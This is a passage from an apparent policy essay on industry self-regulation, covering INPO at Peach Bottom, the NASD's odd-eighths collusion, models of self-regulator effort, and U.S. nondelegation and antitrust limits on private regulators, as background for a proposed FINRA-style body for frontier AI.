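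INPO kept pressing the company after the shutdown. In August 1987 Pate warned a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but the improvements would probably not last because headquarters had not changed. INPO gave the plant another 5 that autumn. According to Pate, the chief executive responded by asking why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. The company also refused to show INPO its internal investigation files until Pate insisted.

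In a January 1988 letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the company's senior management. He wanted the board to bring in outsiders and hold those managers to account. He also asked the chief executive to send copies to the insurer, the utilities that owned shares in the plant and the NRC's top officials.

The president resigned on 3 February, according to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA). The NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) records that a month later the company named his successor and a new head of nuclear operations, and announced that the chief executive would retire in April. TMIA attributes both departures to INPO's criticism.

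The timing fits, but the company was also under pressure from the NRC and from the cost of the shutdown. Zech (1988), the NRC's chairman, told the Senate that INPO's conclusions were similar to the NRC's own, and the NRC had already found the company's first recovery plan inadequate. The shutdown was costing the company about $5 million a month for replacement electricity. INPO did influence the recovery. The company said it had adopted two of Pate's three recommendations, and the NRC asked to know INPO's findings before the plant restarted. The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. It had also fined the company $1.25 million, its largest fine up to then according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), but a company spokesman put the cost of the shutdown much higher, at $300 million.

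INPO's inspectors had seen trouble 27 months before the NRC closed the plant. The company did not fix the problem despite two years of bad grades and private meetings, and Pate recorded no action by the insurer, which was entitled to see every evaluation. Six contract workers, not INPO, exposed the sleeping operators, perhaps because operators stay awake when inspectors are present. INPO seems to have had its greatest influence after the government had closed the plant and the board was losing money every day.

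By Pate's dates, the NRC acted on reports from the engineers at Peach Bottom more than nine months before he asked the company to share his letter with the NRC. This is less flattering to INPO than King and Lenox's account, in which INPO tells the government about a bad plant and the government shuts it, though they may not have had Peach Bottom in mind.

### The cost of secrecy

Confidentiality helps INPO's inspectors. A plant manager will admit more if he doesn't expect his words to appear in a newspaper or in court, and INPO can write more bluntly when only the industry will see the report. Ellis lists confidentiality, numerical grades and tough language among the things that hold members to account.

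People who lived near Peach Bottom in 1986 could not know that INPO had given the plant the lowest possible grade. In September 1988, after months of failed requests for information, Pennsylvania's governor ordered the company and INPO to release their files on the plant. The company appealed, and the state got access to confidential material only through an agreement in February 1989.

Secrecy also makes INPO hard to judge. Outsiders can tell whether a body acts on serious breaches only if they learn about the breaches. They know a lot about Peach Bottom mainly because the government shut the plant down, which brought the documents into public files. At a plant that INPO handled privately, they could not tell whether INPO had applied firm pressure or had only raised the problem quietly and seen no improvement.

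FINRA publishes a monthly report naming the firms and people it has disciplined (FINRA, 2025), and anyone can search its database of cases. Publication adds to the penalty, because customers can avoid a broker with a bad record. It also lets journalists and law firms count the cases and debate the trend. The record is incomplete, since FINRA negotiates the wording of most settlements with the firm and leaves out cases that it resolved informally.

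### Why expulsion is rarely enough

A company expelled from the chemical industry's trade association could keep selling chemicals, but a broker expelled by FINRA loses its right to do business with the public. A reactor owner expelled from INPO could lose its insurance, without which it could not legally run the plant.

But a severe penalty is hard to use, as Braithwaite saw with regulators whose only penalty was taking a television station off the air. Expelling a big broker would put its staff out of work and force its customers to move their accounts. The firm would fight through every stage of appeal, because no settlement could be worse than closing. Courts have also begun to limit how quickly FINRA can expel a firm.

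A smaller penalty can deter more than a larger one if regulators impose it more often. Suppose a broker saves $200,000 by skimping on customer checks, and expulsion would cost it $50 million. A regulator that could only expel firms might expel one such offender in a thousand. The expected penalty is then $50,000, so breaking the rule is profitable. A regulator that could fine the firm $1 million might catch and fine three offenders in ten. That raises the expected penalty to $300,000, and the firm is better off doing the checks.

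A regulator needs a severe penalty in reserve, because a firm might otherwise ignore fines. FINRA's penalties start with a cautionary letter and rise through small and large fines to suspension and expulsion. In 2024, FINRA filed 730 actions and expelled four firms.

INPO also raised the pressure on Peach Bottom in steps. This made it easy to start, but it also let INPO delay the next step. Three years passed between the first clear warning and Pate's letter, and INPO did not go to the utility's board until the plant had already shut. A schedule for these steps would have helped, such as a rule requiring INPO to report two low grades in a row to the board and the regulator.

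### What other industries could copy

FINRA and INPO both have expert inspectors with access to firms, and a firm cannot easily escape either body by resigning. Each can choose between mild and severe responses, and each works alongside a government agency that can act directly, which mattered a great deal at Peach Bottom. These features may not be enough, since FINRA's predecessor also had compulsory membership and failed badly in the 1990s.

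INPO's private methods depend on unusual features of the nuclear industry. There were 54 nuclear utilities in 1988 and fewer than half as many by 2015, so their chief executives could all know one another. An accident at any plant would hurt all the utilities. Ellis points out that they served different regions and competed relatively little. They used much the same technology and had few trade secrets, so one company could let another's engineers inspect its control room without losing business.

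The securities industry has few of these features. FINRA has thousands of member firms that compete for the same customers, and a scandal at one may bring business to another. The owner of a small brokerage in Ohio has little reason to care what another owner in Miami thinks of him. FINRA therefore needs legal powers, professional examiners and fines, a system that costs far more to run than an annual meeting where executives are embarrassed in front of their peers.

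Ellis doubted that other industries could reproduce INPO, although medicine, refining and oil exploration had looked into it. Companies that compete hard and guard their methods would be reluctant to let rivals' engineers in. Such industries could still copy the regular inspections and grades, but they would probably need full-time inspectors bound to secrecy, and a law or an insurer that made every company admit them.

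## Government supervision and the threat of direct regulation

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had criticised Peach Bottom's managers for more than two years before the government closed the plant, and the company replaced its leaders only after the closure. In that case the government strengthened a private body by punishing the firm. Governments can also threaten to pass a law if an industry does nothing, as British ministers did with newspapers. They can review a body's rules and send them back, as the federal supervisor of the power grid does, or rewrite them, as FINRA's supervisor can. They can also censure the body, fine it or end its official role.

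Of the ways a government can control a self-regulatory body, threatening a law takes the least effort, but it works only while the industry believes the threat. The other methods need officials who know what the firms and the self-regulatory body are doing.

### Rules that firms write and the state enforces

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) sets out a scheme called enforced self-regulation. Each company writes safety rules to suit its own operations, and a government agency approves them or sends them back if they are too weak. The company employs its own inspectors, and if managers overrule them, the head of compliance has to tell the agency. Breaking an approved rule is an offence.

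A mining company, for instance, could write ventilation rules for the particular gases in its mine that a national rule might overlook. The agency would need fewer inspectors but more people to read rulebooks, and a small company might struggle to write its own. Ayres and Braithwaite had individual companies in mind, but FINRA and the SEC divide the work in much the same way for a whole industry.

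Braithwaite's ladder of sanctions also has a version for industries. A government starts by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to ordinary regulation in which officials choose whether to punish, and finally to automatic punishment. Firms that prefer the lower steps therefore have a reason to make them work.

### The threat of a law

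Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for a government's ability to impose rules if talks fail. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert studied environmental agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries. They argue that a credible threat of legislation gives firms a strong reason to agree on rules of their own.

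The threat of direct regulation has to be believable. Suppose that regulating itself would cost an industry 30 per firm and that a law would cost 50. If the industry thinks there is a 40% chance of a law, waiting costs it 20 per firm on average, so it will wait. It will regulate itself only if it puts the chance above 60%. The government must also be willing to hold off on the law if the industry does so, since firms gain nothing by regulating themselves if the law is coming anyway.

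Threats of direct regulation tend to fade. Legislators are angriest just after a scandal, and a few years later they may lack the time or the votes to pass a law. British newspapers outlasted the threat of section 40, a rule on legal costs that ministers never brought into force. A body set up under pressure may therefore enforce its rules well at first and become lax later, unless a supervisor keeps watching it.

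### How hard a self-regulator will work

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled how hard a self-regulatory body will try to catch fraud when the government may step in. In their model, an agent such as a broker invests a customer's money, and only the agent knows how the investment turned out. The agent can therefore falsely report a failure and keep the gain.

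Customers can keep an agent honest by promising him a large enough fee for success. They can pay a smaller fee if somebody investigates reported failures, because lying is then riskier. The agents compete with one another for customers, but their association decides how often to investigate. Because the association wants its members to prosper, it investigates less than customers would like, which keeps fees high.

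As an invented example, suppose an investment gains either $100 or nothing, and an agent caught lying loses the $100. If the association investigates 10% of reported failures, a lying agent keeps $90 on average, so customers have to offer a $90 fee to persuade him to be honest. If it investigates half, a $50 fee is enough. The association prefers to investigate 10%, as long as enough customers still invest.

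Now suppose a government agency wants half of the reported failures investigated and will make up any shortfall itself. An investigation costs $30 when the agency does it and $10 when the association does, and customers pay for both. The table shows the results for every 100 reported failures.

| | Association investigates | Government investigates | Total cost | Agent's fee for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
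| No government threat | 10 | 0 | $100 | $90 |
| Association does 10 anyway | 10 | 40 | $1,300 | $50 |
| Association does enough to keep the government out | 50 | 0 | $500 | $50 |

With the government ready to step in, the association can't keep the fee at $90. But it can keep the cost of investigations down, which brings its members more customers. So it investigates 50 cases itself, and the government never has to investigate any.

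The association also stops at 50 investigations, though customers might want 70 at $10 each. DeMarzo and colleagues found that a self-regulator does just enough to keep the government from stepping in, so a government agency that could afford only a few investigations would get little more than that from the industry. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (van Koten and Ortmann, 2016) tested the model in a laboratory experiment, and the results matched its predictions.

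In the model, the government can see what the association is doing before it decides how much to do itself. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, dropped that assumption and let the association announce one policy and follow another. The government then has no reason to trust a promise of 50 investigations, so it carries out all 50 itself. The association does none, because investigations beyond those 50 would only lower its members' fees further. In the example, the cost rises to $1,500, three times what the association would have spent on the same work.

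Van Koten's experiments also supported this prediction. He suggests a fairly light remedy, in which the government would check whether the body does what it has announced and penalise it if it doesn't, but would not have to run the body or choose its priorities. If the body kept its inspections secret, the government could not check even this without special access.

### When threats backfire

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how firms respond to government pressure, and when a commitment to self-regulation leads to better compliance practices and results rather than being only symbolic. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act. Some of the plants had committed to self-regulation through an Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for plants that looked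 for their own violations and reported them.

Plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

Government surveillance helped self-regulation, but companies were less likely to keep commitments they made under an explicit threat. Short and Toffel explain this by managers' motives. A manager who volunteers may feel bound by the promise, while one who signs up to escape a penalty may do only enough to avoid it. Surveillance of competitors may help because it reassures a careful manager that rivals aren't saving money by breaking the rules.

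The plants that volunteered may also have been more committed from the start. Regulators tend to threaten firms they already distrust, and researchers can learn only part of what regulators know from a plant's past violations. The study therefore doesn't prove that removing a threat would make a reluctant firm more sincere. It also concerns individual plants, with no industry body between them and the government.

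The results fit DeMarzo's model better than they first appear to. In the model, the government watches what the association does and stands ready to step in where it falls short, which is closer to surveillance than to an explicit threat. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary deterrence, and their finding about poor compliers suggests it is least useful for the firms that most need to improve.

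### The missing odd eighths

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, had a powerful government supervisor and still failed to police its most important members. Dealers organised it in 1939, after Congress passed a law on trading outside the stock exchanges. By the early 1990s it owned Nasdaq, the country's second-largest stock market, and was responsible for regulating it.

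Nasdaq relied on dealers called market makers, who offered to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The spread, which is the gap between the best buying price and the best selling price, is a cost to investors. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so an investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight away would lose $125 if the spread was an eighth and $250 if it was a quarter.

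In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), Christie and Schultz examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks. In 70 of them, including Apple, market makers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. Some busy stocks had more than 50 competing market makers, any of whom could have attracted attention with a better price. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads did not explain the pattern, which raised the suspicion that market makers were tacitly colluding.

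Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that on 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using many more odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple's spreads followed on the next trading day. Publicity may not have been the only reason, because at a meeting on 24 May an NASD executive had urged market makers to narrow their spreads. Lower costs are an unlikely explanation, since the dealers' costs can hardly have halved in a few days.

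Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, argued that the pattern could be explained without collusion. Brokers often sent their customers' orders to a favoured dealer, who only had to match the best displayed price. A dealer who quoted a better price might therefore win little extra business.

This probably did weaken competition, but it can't explain what the SEC found. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recordings from traders' telephone lines and questioned many of the traders. They found that market makers had harassed colleagues who narrowed the spread, and had sometimes refused to trade with them. On Instinet, a private trading system whose prices the public couldn't see, market makers used odd and even eighths almost equally for the same stocks. The Justice Department found no evidence that all the dealers had ever made an express agreement, but the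 SEC thought the convention harmed investors regardless.

### What the association already knew

The NASD had evidence of the convention four years before the newspapers did. At a June 1990 meeting of its Trading Committee, one member called the practice an "ethic", and two others said a dealer who broke it would get telephone calls. The committee decided this was a matter for the traders' own trade association.

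In June 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's top managers a memo about the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed their spreads. He recommended protecting those dealers from harassment, but the NASD did not investigate. After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD issued public denials and sponsored economic research to discredit it.

The NASD was a clear case of capture, and its structure made capture easy. Committees drawn largely from member firms decided which firms could join and whether staff could bring a disciplinary case, and they also judged the case. Market makers held most of the seats on the committees that ran the disciplinary process and the market. The people with the most to lose from an investigation could therefore decline to start one, without anyone having to bribe an official.

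Market makers also benefited from the way the NASD used its powers against their rivals. Some firms traded heavily through an automatic system for small orders. Market makers disliked this system because it held them to their quoted prices. The NASD gave these firms special examinations and sometimes delayed similar firms' applications to join. The SEC didn't rule on whether particular firms deserved this treatment, and some may have broken the rules.

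But the NASD was far more lenient with market makers. The small-order firms filed several thousand complaints that market makers had refused to trade at their quoted prices. An NASD committee excluded most of these complaints, using criteria that conflicted with the rule it was supposed to enforce.

The SEC also counted formal disciplinary actions against firms that belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms.

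| NASD actions against these firms | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For refusing to honour a quoted price | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| For breaking the rules on reporting trades | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

The SEC opened its formal inquiry in the autumn of 1994, and the number of cases jumped the next year. Dealers had been breaking the rules before the jump. SEC staff found that they reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. It seems the NASD could have enforced these rules all along and did so once the SEC was paying attention, which fits DeMarzo's model fairly well.

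### The 1996 settlement

In August 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had violated the Securities Exchange Act by not complying with some of its own rules and by failing to enforce federal law and other NASD rules. The SEC censured the NASD, which accepted the penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD also committed to spending $100 million over five years to improve surveillance, inspection and enforcement.

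The settlement, together with reforms that the NASD had already begun, changed who made the decisions:

- People from outside the industry took a majority of the seats on the NASD's board.
- One subsidiary took over regulation and another ran Nasdaq. Industry and non-industry directors had equal numbers on each subsidiary's board.
- Staff no longer needed permission from committees of industry members to bring a case.
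- Professional hearing officers took charge of disciplinary hearings, though industry members kept a majority on each panel.
- The NASD agreed to build a record of every order from its arrival to its completion, so that staff could reconstruct what dealers had done.

The SEC also introduced new rules on handling orders, which took effect in stages from January 1997 (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb 2003). The most important brought the prices that market makers offered on systems such as Instinet into Nasdaq's public quotes. A dealer could no longer offer a better price in private while the public saw only the wider spread. The SEC had used its reserve power to make the convention harder to sustain, so enforcement depended less on catching traders making threatening calls.

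The NASD's conflict of interest as the owner of Nasdaq took longer to end. Ten years after the censure, the SEC's *Self-regulatory organizations; proposed rule changes* (2006) approved rules for separating Nasdaq from the NASD.

The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for preventing the dealers' conduct. It had supervised the NASD throughout, but Simaan and colleagues trace its investigation to the publicity over Christie and Schultz's findings. These outside researchers, who had access to trading data, had noticed a problem that the SEC had missed or tolerated for years.

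### What independent directors can do

In DeMarzo's model, a self-regulator is lax because it aims to make its members better off. Independent directors are meant to change that aim. A retired judge or an investors' representative has no trading profits to protect and is more likely to ask why an inquiry has not begun.

But a majority of outsiders on the main board achieves little if the decisions are made elsewhere. In 1994 the NASD appointed a committee under the former senator Warren Rudman to review its structure. The committee found that the old board was poorly placed to regulate Nasdaq. The Trading Committee, which mainly represented market makers, had filled the gap. Even if outsiders had held most of the board seats in 1990, they might never have heard about that June's discussion of the pricing "ethic".

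The reforms therefore had to cover the committees and the staff as well. The settlement required an internal audit staff that reported directly to the board and could investigate possible anticompetitive practices on its own initiative. Without such a staff, independent directors depend on managers to tell them what is wrong, and the NASD's managers had done nothing about the 1992 memo.

A body can also satisfy a rule on independence by stretching the definition of a public member. The last special audit required under the settlement criticised the NASD for having too few public members on its board and committees. The NASD had counted outside directors of brokerage firms as members of the public, although the SEC had said in 1997 that they belonged to the industry.

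Outsiders usually know less about the business, so the SEC left industry members in the majority on hearing panels for their expertise. This seems a reasonable compromise, because a panel member who understands trading can help judge a case but can no longer stop it from being brought.

Capture could be harder to prevent in a smaller industry. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), an opinion article by Joseph Hoefer, notes that a FINRA-style body for frontier AI might begin with only a handful of members, whereas FINRA has thousands. Hoefer supports such a body but would not let its members decide which companies it covers. But a large membership offers limited protection. The NASD also had thousands of members, and one well-organised group still dominated it.

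### When supervision becomes control

Too much supervision could defeat the purpose of delegating. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this has gradually happened in the securities industry.

Congress gave stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, said the government would keep a loaded shotgun behind the door and hope never to use it. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers. The SEC gained approval or review over more of the exchanges' and the NASD's rules and disciplinary decisions, and more power to change their rules and write its own. In 1983, as Hoefer notes, Congress made it generally compulsory for brokers to join a self-regulatory body.

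Frazier calls the result "federalization". The private body still does most of the daily work, but the government increasingly determines its rules and reviews its decisions. Each new layer of approval and appeal also brings back some of the delay that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. There are also constitutional reasons for close supervision, so a government can't simply choose to supervise less.

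The body could end up worse than an ordinary agency, losing the speed and independence of a private organisation without becoming answerable to voters. Hoefer recalls an earlier Washington Examiner article that described such bodies as an "administrative state inside the administrative state" and called for their abolition.

Frazier's objection is serious, and he is right about the direction of the law. But he doesn't measure how much speed or expertise has been lost through the change, and he accepts that some of it was justified. Before 1975, the SEC generally had to choose between ending a self-regulatory body's registration and making a rule of its own, so it rarely took action against these bodies. Part of what Frazier calls federalization gave the SEC milder penalties that it could impose without destroying the body. The SEC lists four cases between 1980 and 1992, including censures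 of the Philadelphia and Boston stock exchanges and a $2 million penalty for a clearing company.

The NASD's failure also came 15 years after Congress expanded the SEC's powers. In 1990 the government had a great deal of legal control over the NASD, yet market makers could still set aside a complaint about their own prices. More legal power over a self-regulatory body evidently doesn't guarantee more influence over what it does.

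A supervisor may be able to avoid both problems by leaving the body to write most of the rules and bring most of the cases, while regularly analysing the same data as the body's own staff. When SEC staff examined trading data that had been readily available to the NASD, they found numerous violations of the reporting rules, especially on large orders. They could have run the same analysis years earlier without taking over any of the NASD's work.

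## Legal limits on private regulatory power

Under the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation, a private body in the United States can use government power over firms only if a government agency stays in charge of it. So although the SEC supervised the NASD poorly for years, Congress could not have fixed this by letting the NASD operate unsupervised. A purely voluntary body avoids this rule but may break antitrust law, because its members are competitors who have agreed to punish one another.

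### Two coal cases

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress and executive power to the President. Courts have concluded that neither may delegate its power to private people whom voters cannot remove and officials do not control. The main precedents are two Supreme Court cases about coal.

In 1935 Congress tried to rescue coal companies from ruinous competition. Its new law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum working hours with the miners' representatives, and every company in the scheme then had to accept them. Similar agreements in each district set minimum wages. Companies could legally stay out, but they paid far more tax. The law taxed coal sales at 15% and refunded nine-tenths of the tax to companies in the scheme, so a mine with sales of $1 million owed $15,000 if it joined and $150,000 if it didn't.

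In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935, calling it delegation "in its most obnoxious form". The Act let large producers set the labour costs of their smaller rivals without an official's approval.

Congress tried again the next year with a law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices and a federal commission approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the industry only helped the commission, which made the final decision.

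The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy. The company estimates how much money the programme needs, and the estimate affects what telephone companies pay. The Court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission can revise the estimate, which has no effect until the Commission adopts it.

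### The horseracing authority

Congress gave a private body much more power in 2020, when it replaced 38 state systems for regulating thoroughbred racing with a national one. Under FTC supervision, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority writes rules on doping and track safety, investigates suspected violations, and fines or suspends violators. Industry fees fund it, but five of its nine board members must come from outside the industry.

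At first the FTC had to approve any of the authority's rules that were consistent with the law, even if it thought them unwise. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's choice. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in November 2022 that this gave a private body the final say over federal law. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, much as the SEC can with FINRA's. Three appeals courts have since accepted the authority's power to write rules.

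Courts have disagreed about the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority's power to enforce its rules. The authority's investigators can search a barn, demand records and bring charges without asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Anyone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the FTC, and both can review the case from scratch. But the penalty takes effect in the meantime unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

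The Sixth Circuit, whose region includes Kentucky, upheld the authority's enforcement powers in *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025). Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, they had to show that the authority could never enforce it constitutionally. The court answered that the FTC could reverse any penalty and could make rules requiring the authority to get permission before investigating anyone. The authority itself had proposed a rule in September 2025 that would require the FTC's approval for subpoenas and lawsuits. The court did not mind whether the FTC supervised strictly or leniently, as long as it had the power to take control.

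The Fifth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in June 2026. In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) wrote that FTC review comes too late, after the private body has searched, charged and fined somebody. He imagined a city that let car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers. Anyone would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the law, even if the police reviewed the fines afterwards.

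Duncan also pointed to actual cases. In one, investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a vet had forgotten in his trailer, and the authority fined him $5,000 and suspended him for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. In another, the authority fined a woman $55,000 and suspended her for four years, but she settled before the judge or the FTC ruled.

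The two courts also disagreed about what the FTC could change. Duncan thought Congress had given the authority the power to investigate and sue, so the FTC could not take that power back by making a rule. He contrasted the FTC with the SEC, which can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove FINRA's directors for cause or end FINRA's official role. But he expressly left open whether FINRA's position is constitutional. The Sixth Circuit relied on a long line of cases upholding bodies like FINRA. Duncan replied that those cases had not dealt with a nondelegation challenge to enforcement power.

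The Fifth Circuit describes enforcement more realistically. Most of FINRA's cases against firms end in settlements, and if the horseracing authority's do too, the FTC will seldom use its power to reverse a penalty. But the Sixth Circuit has a good legal argument, because the commission's control in *Adkins* came from the powers it held, regardless of how often it used them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the Sixth Circuit was satisfied with the FTC's formal authority, while the Fifth Circuit paid more attention to who really made the decisions.

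The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In June 2025 it set aside three appeals courts' rulings on the horseracing authority and told them to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. In mid-2026, Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported that the Eighth Circuit had yet to rule again and that the horseracing law remained in effect. *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go* (Thornton, 2026) reports that Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana have asked the Supreme Court to review their defeat in the Sixth Circuit. Gulf Coast Racing, a challenger in the Fifth Circuit case, has also petitioned the Court, according to the docket-tracking site Supreme Court Report.

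A supervised body also has to satisfy ordinary administrative law. The companies that run the Kentucky Derby and the Belmont Stakes challenged the horse racing authority's method of setting fees, which was based on each state's total prize money. A federal court in Kentucky found the method arbitrary even though the FTC had approved it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026). That approval had made the fees subject to the standard of reasoned decision-making that applies to the FTC itself.

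### Expulsion before review

FINRA now has less power to impose its most severe penalty, expulsion. It accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage, of violating an earlier order and began a fast-track case that could have led to the firm's immediate expulsion. Alpine could have appealed to the SEC only after closing its securities business.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that expelling a firm from FINRA before the SEC reviews the decision probably violates the private nondelegation doctrine. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling* (2024) explains that FINRA may not expel Alpine in a fast-track case until the SEC has fully reviewed the decision or the time for seeking a review has run out. The ruling is preliminary, covers only one firm, and does not affect FINRA's other penalties.

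The court treated expulsion differently because, as Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, put it, the SEC cannot reverse the damage afterwards. If the SEC cancels a $100,000 fine after a year, FINRA can return the money. But a brokerage that closed a year ago has lost its customers and staff, and winning its appeal will not bring them back.

Taken together, the cases require more government control as a private body's decisions become harder to undo.

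| What the private body does | What control the government needs |
|---|---|
| Gives advice or makes estimates | An agency decides whether to adopt them |
| Writes binding rules | An agency approves each rule first and can change it later |
| Investigates and fines | Courts disagree on whether full review afterwards is enough |
| Expels a firm from its industry | An agency can review the decision before it takes effect |

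The closer a sanction comes to a ban, the more important it is that a government agency can review it before it takes effect. Some intermediate cases are uncertain. For example, a six-month suspension is formally temporary, but it might put a small brokerage out of business as surely as expulsion would. The Sixth Circuit said that a company could bring a challenge like Alpine's if the horseracing authority forced it to shut down.

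### When competitors punish a competitor

The nondelegation doctrine limits bodies that use government power. A voluntary association has no such power, but it is subject to the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts can treat an association's decision as an agreement among its members. A company that wins an antitrust case normally collects three times its losses, so one disputed expulsion could cost an association far more than it collects in dues.

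In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), the Supreme Court held that a dress designers' guild had organized an illegal boycott to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild wrote its own rules and enforced them by sending shoppers to inspect stores, auditing members' books, holding hearings and fining members who broke the rules. The Court held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was also unlawful.

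Courts have since become more tolerant. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative had expelled an office-supply shop. The Supreme Court said that expulsion was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete. An association can therefore expel a member fairly safely if membership matters little, but expulsion carries serious legal risk when membership is essential to doing business, which is also when it is a strong sanction. This risk is one reason voluntary bodies prefer guidance and private persuasion to penalties.

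### A letter about boilers

A standards body can get into legal trouble without punishing anyone. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes a boiler code that most states had made law by the early 1980s. McDonnell & Miller was the leading maker of a safety device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. In 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer with a device that waited briefly before cutting off the fuel.

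A McDonnell & Miller vice-president was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to ASME about time delays. The chairman then prepared the answer, which an ASME employee sent on the society's letterhead. The letter wrongly implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage customers from buying one.

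In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers had done in its name. ASME had not approved their scheme or gained anything from it, but the Court thought liability would encourage the society to watch its committees more closely. ASME could not fine Hydrolevel or take the company's product off the market, but ASME's opinion carried great weight with customers because so many states relied on ASME's code.

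Congress reduced this risk somewhat in 2004. A standards organisation that notifies the government of its work can limit any damages to the actual loss. The protection does not cover the companies that help write the standards.

### Routes to antitrust immunity

Companies are generally free to lobby the government for a law that would hurt their rivals, but that freedom is limited when they try to influence a private body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit at its annual meeting. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, even though many local governments routinely adopted the association's code.

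A state government can protect a body from federal antitrust law by putting it under real supervision. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauticians and shops in malls began to offer cheap teeth whitening, dentists complained, and the board sent out at least 47 letters telling people to stop. Many of the letters warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime, although state law did not mention whitening. The cheaper providers left the market as a result.

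In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected the board's argument that it was immune from federal antitrust law because it was a state agency. A board controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if it follows a clear state policy to restrict competition and the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not compete in that market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must be able to veto or change them.

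The Court added that the potential for supervision is not enough. North Carolina's dental board had official powers, but nobody in the state government had reviewed its decision to send the letters. This standard is stricter than the Sixth Circuit's test for nondelegation, which the horseracing authority met because the FTC had the power to control it, even if the FTC seldom used that power.

Congress can also grant antitrust immunity by statute, and courts sometimes infer it where antitrust law would disrupt another federal system of regulation. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections with two dealers in Texas, without telling the dealers why. The Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim, partly because the SEC could not review that kind of decision. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court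 rejected an antitrust challenge to the exchange's fixed commission rates, which the SEC had the power to change and had been reviewing for years.

Government supervision therefore makes a self-regulatory body's power over firms constitutional, and it can protect the body when a punished firm sues. That protection matters for AI developers because a voluntary group that tried to block a member's model could look like competitors keeping a rival's product off the market. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Until it does, he would have the President use the Defense Production Act, a national-security law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

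### Whether an AI version of FINRA would be constitutional

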